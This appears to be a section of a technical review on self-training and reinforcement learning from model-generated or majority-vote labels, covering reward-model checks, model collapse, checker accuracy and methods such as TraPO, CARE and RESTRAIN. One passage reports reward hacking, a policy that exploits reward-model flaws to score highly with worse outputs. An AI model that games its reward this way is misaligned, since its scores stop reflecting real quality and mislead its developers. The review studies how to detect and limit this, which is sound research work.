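Two sets of news text can still differ in subject matter. Bogoychev and Sennrich (2019), in *Domain, Translationese and Noise in Synthetic Data for Neural Machine Translation*, point out that French newspapers cover local subjects, such as elections in Quebec, while the English news in their tests was mostly American or international. Back-translating English news therefore trains a French-to-English system on the subjects English newspapers cover. Self-training can use French news directly, and it usually scored higher BLEU than back-translation on text originally written in French.

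Human judges again disagreed with BLEU. On the French originals, they rated back-translation 4.05 out of 5 for fluency and self-training 3.60. The two did not differ significantly in how well they conveyed the meaning. At least for news, good outputs seem to matter more than a perfect match between training inputs and real ones.

### Choosing which inputs to train on

A developer can leave out any parts of the pool that do harm. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, worked with models of about 25 and 150 billion parameters at ByteDance. Adding five million new prompts to their original one million brought no improvement, and test scores began to fall after about 3,500 training steps.

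Their reward model compared each output with a reference, which was a correct answer for reasoning tasks and the best of several earlier outputs for other tasks. A score above 0.5 was supposed to mean that the new output was better. About 90% of the new prompts produced such scores, but when Shen and colleagues read the outputs, they found that many of the high-scoring ones were worse than the references, and that the highest-scoring ones were the most suspect. The policy was exploiting flaws in the reward model, a problem known as reward hacking.

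They therefore kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores, after adjusting for differences between types of task. For the larger model, this raised the overall score on their harder test set from 34.0 to 35.1. Training first on mathematics and programming, where the rewards were more reliable, raised it to 35.4. In a human evaluation, the two changes together raised the score from 64.4 to 67.6. Keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts gave worse results than keeping 10%.

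Low scores are only indirect evidence that the reward is trustworthy. A prompt can score low because it is hard, because the policy hasn't yet learned to exploit a flaw in the reward model, or because the reward model gives good answers low scores. Shen and colleagues didn't measure the reward model's accuracy on the prompts they kept.

Their preference for hard prompts differs from earlier work they cite, in which removing overly difficult examples improved DPO. The two conflict less than they seem to, because a low score from a learned reward model doesn't mean that the policy always fails. With a reliable checker, the most useful problems are those that the policy solves some of the time, because GRPO gets no training signal from a group of attempts that all succeed or all fail. A group of eight attempts contains both successes and failures 99% of the time if the success rate is 50%, 57%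 of the time if it is 10% or 90%, and only 15% of the time if it is 2% or 98%.

Selection can also create a new mismatch. If a developer removes the kinds of question that users often ask, the policy gets no direct practice on them. Removing them is better than training on a reward that favours worse answers, but collecting judgements or demonstrations for them may be better than either.

### What a developer can measure before training

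The most direct way to check the reward model on the unlabelled inputs is to sample some of them, have the starting policy write two outputs for each, and ask people which is better. The reward model's accuracy is the share of pairs it ranks the same way people do. A developer should calculate this separately for each language, subject or source, because the overall average can hide a failure in one of them.

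This takes more judgements than one might expect. Oliver and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to estimate how far a measured accuracy may be from the true one. With 95% confidence, the margin of error for n independent pairs is at most

√( ln 40 / (2n) )

In the earlier example, a random sample of 200 pairs would include about 60 from the part of the pool where accuracy is 45%. The margin for those 60 is 18 percentage points, so the developer couldn't tell whether the reward model was better or worse than guessing. Reducing the margin to five points would take 738 pairs from that part alone, which would cost about $500 at $0.67 per judgement. These figures use Hoeffding's inequality, which is cautious. The usual normal approximation gives about 380 pairs.

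Developers can also estimate coverage from the same sample if the judges mark whether each output is good enough as well as which one is better. They need some inputs from real users to detect a mismatch with real use. Zouhar and colleagues compared vocabularies, which requires no judgements, and found that biomedical text shared fewer words with the usual test domains than those domains shared with one another. Different vocabulary is a warning, but it doesn't show whether the reward model or the policy will fail.

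All these checks use the starting policy's outputs, and training changes those outputs. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which translating the prompts into other languages lowered a reward model's accuracy from 72.3% to 70.3%, while replacing some words in the responses with random ones lowered it to 65.7%. A reward model that handles the pool's inputs well may still misjudge the responses the policy later writes to them.

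A small sample is also likely to miss rare flaws. The flaw described earlier affected one output in 1,000, so a sample of 200 pairs has a 67% chance of containing no output with that flaw.

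## What makes the gains last over repeated rounds?

In the majority-vote runs described earlier, accuracy rose and then fell. Whether gains last depends largely on whether each round of self-training adds outside information, such as human-written outputs or a checker's verdicts, or only reuses the model's own predictions.

### Training each model on the last one's output

In the purest form of recycling, each model after the first learns only from data generated by the one before it. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call the resulting decline model collapse. Rare kinds of data disappear first, and eventually the outputs have little variety. This differs from the collapse of self-rewarded training, despite the name.

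Suppose the real data are numbers from a normal distribution with a variance of 1. In each round, we estimate the mean and variance from 100 numbers, then draw 100 new numbers from the fitted distribution for the next round. Some estimates of the variance are too high and others too low, but these errors multiply, so they don't cancel. A 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original. In a typical run the variance shrinks by about 1% per round, to 0.36 after 100 rounds and 0.006 after 500.

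Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance goes to zero with probability 1 if each round uses only data from the round before and the sample size stays fixed. Larger samples delay the decline. With 10,000 numbers per round, the decline would take about 100 times as many rounds.

They also fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia text, then trained each later model on text written by the one before. The later models learned part of the task but predicted real text less well. When every round included a random 10% of the original data, performance degraded only slightly. Those runs also trained for ten epochs instead of five, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the real data.

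### Keeping the real data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, asked what happens when synthetic data join the real data instead of replacing them. Their theory uses linear regression with T examples, d features and noise of variance σ². Each round fits the model, then generates new outputs for the same inputs with fresh noise. Let B = σ²d/(T − d − 1), the expected error of the first model. The error after n rounds is

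data replaced: B · n

all data kept: B · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) ≤ B · π²/6 ≈ 1.64B

With σ² = 1, d = 10 and T = 111, B is 0.1. The middle column of the table shows a third case, in which the latest model generates the whole dataset but the dataset grows as fast as it would if all the data were kept.

| Round | Data replaced | Replaced by a growing synthetic set | All data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
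| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.293 | 0.155 |
| 100 | 10.000 | 0.519 | 0.163 |
| Limit | none | none | 0.164 |

More synthetic data slows the growth of the error, but stopping it requires keeping the earlier data. The outputs added in round i make up 1/i of the dataset at that point, so their noise adds only 1/i² to the squared error. The formulas assume at least two more examples than features, uncorrelated features with equal variance, and linear data. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) finds the same limit in a wider family of statistical models.

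By round 100, only 1% of the kept data are real. *Position* (2025), which compares competing definitions of model collapse, points out that a constant share of real data is sufficient but not necessary to keep error from growing.

Even when all the data are kept, the error never falls below its first-round level. The real data preserve what the first model learned, but later rounds add nothing to it. Self-training can bring lasting improvement only if something else supplies information.

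Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw the same contrast in small language models trained on simple children's stories, where the "real" stories came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A model with nine million parameters had a loss of 1.82 in the first round. By the fourth round, the loss was 2.39 when new data replaced the old and 1.74 when the old data was kept. The slight improvement with kept data may only reflect longer training, because that dataset grew each round. When sampling favoured likely words more strongly, replacing the data raised the loss to 9.85 by the tenth round, compared with 2.91 under ordinary sampling. This suggests a risk for self-training, which often uses a model's most probable outputs as pseudo-labels.

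Keeping the old data worked less well for a model that generated pictures of faces. Its error still rose, though much more slowly than when new data replaced the old, and details such as glasses became rarer.

Two other works address different questions about how much real data is enough, so their results only seem to contradict each other. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that even 1% real data changes the outcome. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) proves that even a small share of poor synthetic data can stop a model from improving. A little real data may stop the error from growing over repeated rounds. But if a fixed share s of the dataset follows a wrong rule, the error can't fall below an amount proportional to s², however large the dataset becomes.

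### How accurate must a checker be?

A checker brings new information into every round because it can reject outputs that the model believes. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out how accurate it has to be. Suppose a share e of the model's labels are wrong, and the checker keeps a share φ of the correct labels and ψ of the wrong ones. Correct labels outnumber wrong ones after selection if

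(1 − e)φ > eψ, which means e < φ/(φ + ψ)

The right-hand side is the breakdown point. Without selection, φ and ψ are both 1 and the breakdown point is 50%. The 20-billion-parameter verifier that Dash and colleagues tested accepted 87% of satisfied requirements and 28% of unsatisfied ones. By this formula, its breakdown point would be 76% wrong labels. A verifier can reject many correct outputs and still be useful, as long as it rejects a larger share of the wrong ones.

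In the theorem, a model trained on the selected labels is always right below the breakdown point and always wrong above it. This sharp change depends on two possible labels, a linear classifier, unlimited data and a checker that evaluates each example independently.

Feng and colleagues then trained a Transformer to calculate the eigenvalues of small matrices. It was within 1% of the right answer on 20.2% of problems. When it produced 50 candidates for each problem, at least one was right 60.4% of the time, but the candidate it gave the highest probability was right only 19.2% of the time, so the model's probabilities were a poor guide to which candidates were right.

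A new model trained on ten million unchecked answers did worse than the original model, which had learned from 200,000 correct examples. With a perfect checker, accuracy nearly doubled. A noisy checker helped once its breakdown point exceeded about 65%, which means it could let through roughly half of the wrong answers. The theory would require about 80%, the original model's error rate. The threshold was probably lower in the experiment because wrong eigenvalues can differ from one another, whereas with two possible labels, all wrong answers to a question are the same.

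A model that writes better isn't always better at judging outputs. In a test on news summaries written by Llama 2, selection by the stronger Llama 3 worked about as well as random selection. Choosing the summaries to which Llama 2 itself gave the highest probability worked better, perhaps because these were easier to learn from. The best method compared each summary with a human-written one, which a developer short of demonstrations wouldn't have.

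These experiments retrained the model only once, and a checker's flaws can take many rounds to matter. Suppose 20% of a policy's outputs are correct, and the checker keeps 90% of those and 30% of ordinary wrong ones. One output in 1,000 has a flaw that the checker always accepts. If each round reproduces exactly what the checker kept, this is how the outputs change:

| Rounds | Correct outputs | Outputs with the flaw |
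|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 43% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 98% | 0.8% |
| 50 | 51% | 49% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 99.5% |

After five rounds, the results look excellent and the flaw is almost invisible. Updating the reward model, as in the experiments with repeated human judgements, is meant to catch such flaws before they spread.

### Trusting problems that behave like labelled ones

When no checker is available, a developer can pay for the true answers to some of the problems. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TraPO*, use a small set of answered problems to decide which majority votes to trust:

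1. Train only on the labelled problems at first, while recording how the model's attempts at every problem change.
2. For each labelled problem, record the share of attempts that match the true answer after each pass through the data. For each unlabelled problem, record the share that match the majority vote.
3. Compare the path of each unlabelled problem with the average path of the labelled ones.
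4. Train on the labelled problems and on the unlabelled ones with the most similar paths, using majority votes as the latter's answers.

The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A labelled problem here has a known final answer but no written solution.

| Training problems | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 45,000 unlabelled, majority vote | 38.2 |
| 1,000 labelled | 39.4 |
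| 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled, majority vote | 39.2 |
| 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled, TraPO | 42.6 |
| 4,000 labelled | 43.1 |
| 4,000 labelled and 12,000 unlabelled, TraPO | 45.6 |
| 45,000 labelled | 45.5 |

Adding 3,000 unlabelled problems brought no gain with ordinary majority votes, but with TraPO it brought 86% of the gain from labelling them. TraPO's selection had to be strict, since accepting the most similar half of the problems reduced the average to 38.5%.

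TraPO with 4,000 labels matched training on all 45,000. Yang, Zhu and colleagues say it did better on every benchmark, but in their results, training on all the labels scored higher on AIME 2024 and AMC. They also used a validation set to choose the best checkpoint, so these scores don't show what would have happened if training had continued. On a Llama model, training without labels collapsed within tens of steps, while TraPO kept improving.

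It is unclear why similar paths should identify correct votes. The method measures similarity by the cosine, which ignores a path's overall height. Suppose the average success rate on the labelled problems rises from 30% to 40%, 50% and 60%, while seven out of eight attempts at an unlabelled problem agree on the same wrong answer throughout. The unlabelled problem's path is flat, but its similarity is still 0.97. In practice, Yang, Zhu and colleagues found that the model did much better on the problems with the most similar paths, but the method could still accept a wrong answer that most attempts consistently agree on.

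### Choosing which answers to buy

TraPO starts with a given set of labels. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) instead choose which problems to label during training. They measure a label's value by the distance between the GRPO advantages calculated from the true answer and those calculated from the majority vote.

Suppose five of eight solutions agree on a wrong answer and the other three are right. The vote then pushes every solution in the wrong direction, and the distance between its update and the one the true answer would give is 5.66, the largest possible. If none of the eight is right, the true answer gives no update, and the distance is 2.83. If the vote is right, the distance is zero, so obtaining the true answer would not change the update.

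The paper's method, CARE, has to predict this distance because it depends on the true answer. One small network uses the model's internal state, the lengths of its solutions and the distribution of its answers to estimate whether the vote is right. CARE accepts the votes that look most reliable. For the remaining problems, a second network predicts the distance, and CARE requests the true answers to those with the largest predictions. It drops all other problems from that training step. Each requested answer also helps train the two networks.

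The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for three Qwen3 base models, with a label budget of 20%.

| Training | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9 | 14.7 | 25.4 |
| Majority votes only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 20% of labels chosen at random, votes for the rest | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20% of labels chosen by CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| All labels | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

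CARE achieved 85 to 95% of the gain from full labelling. Adding true labels for a randomly chosen fifth of the problems barely improved on majority votes alone, and those runs still collapsed. Training only on that fifth worked better than also using majority votes for the other problems. When Wang, Lu and colleagues used the true answers to remove every wrong majority vote, training on the remaining votes was stable. A few true labels therefore don't protect a model that keeps training on many wrong ones.

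The budget covers answers to 20% of the problems in each batch, and training passed through the 17,398 problems twice. If CARE chose different problems the second time, a developer would need answers to 40% of the pool.

### Limiting bad votes without true answers

Yu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *RESTRAIN*, tried to make majority votes safer when training has no true answers. They first found, on about 14,000 mathematics problems, that smaller majorities were right less often, and in one trained model this decline was almost linear. A correct solution was often present but outvoted when agreement was moderate, and often absent when agreement was very low.

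RESTRAIN makes three changes to majority-vote training:

- It gives some weight to every answer, with more for the more frequent ones.
- If no answer gets at least three of 16 votes, it lowers the probability of all 16 solutions.
- It gives less weight to problems on which the starting model's solutions disagreed. These weights stay fixed throughout training.

RESTRAIN raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score across six benchmarks from 38.0% to 51.0%, compared with 42.2% for training on ordinary majority votes and 51.4% for training on true answers. RESTRAIN nearly matched training on true answers in large part because of one science benchmark, on which it scored 80.9% and training on true answers scored 73.7%. On the four mathematics benchmarks, RESTRAIN achieved about 80% of the gain from training on true answers.

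Ordinary majority-vote training collapsed after about 50 steps, while RESTRAIN, which keeps each problem's weight fixed, remained stable. When Yu and colleagues updated the weights during training, the model collapsed at around 100 steps, presumably because it grew more confident in wrong answers, which raised the weights of the problems it was getting wrong. Although weights from the starting model contain no new information about mathematics, later training can't corrupt them.

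RESTRAIN also depends on its settings. One parameter controls how strongly frequent answers dominate. The average score was 51.0% at the best value, 0.5, but fell to 42.2% at 0.25 and to 37.0% at 1, which is below the starting score. Doubling the penalty for weak votes reduced the average to 39.1%. Yu and colleagues compared these settings on benchmarks with known answers. A developer without known answers would have had no reliable way to find the good settings.

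Early stopping is simpler, but it also needs a small set of labelled problems, because the self-assigned reward can't show when to stop. A developer has to track accuracy on those problems and keep the best checkpoint. This preserves the gains already made, but training ends without adding more.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Outside information needed | What it limits | Length of the tests |
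|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping real data | The original outputs | Growth of error from round to round | Four rounds for the language-model losses above |
| Selection by a checker | A verdict on each output | Training on wrong outputs | One round |
| TraPO | 1,000 or 4,000 true answers | Votes on problems unlike the labelled ones | About 26 hours on eight GPUs with 4,000 problems |
| CARE | True answers for 20% of each batch | The most misleading votes | About 540 steps |
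| RESTRAIN | None in training, but labelled tests to choose settings | Weak majorities and growing overconfidence | More than 1,500 steps |
| Early stopping | A labelled validation set | Losses after the peak | Ends at the peak |

Several encouraging results come from runs with fewer steps than similar runs took to fail. Wilson and colleagues found that training Qwen3-4B-Base on votes for 20 steps produced most of the single-attempt gain that training on true answers did. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, majority-vote training of the same model collapsed soon after step 50. Dash and colleagues' tests of their repair for self-verification were also too short to rule out a later collapse. The step counts are only roughly comparable, because the projects used different batch sizes and settings.

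The evidence for CARE is stronger, because it stayed stable while the majority-vote runs it was compared with collapsed. But its runs lasted only about 500 steps, and the most stable self-rewarded training in He, Zuo and colleagues' experiments took 1,000 steps to collapse. Wang, Lu and colleagues also define success by a method's best checkpoint, which doesn't show whether the gains last.

RESTRAIN ran the longest test, which shows how late a failure can appear. Without the fixed problem weights, accuracy at first rose slightly faster than with the full method, then dropped sharply after 1,500 steps.
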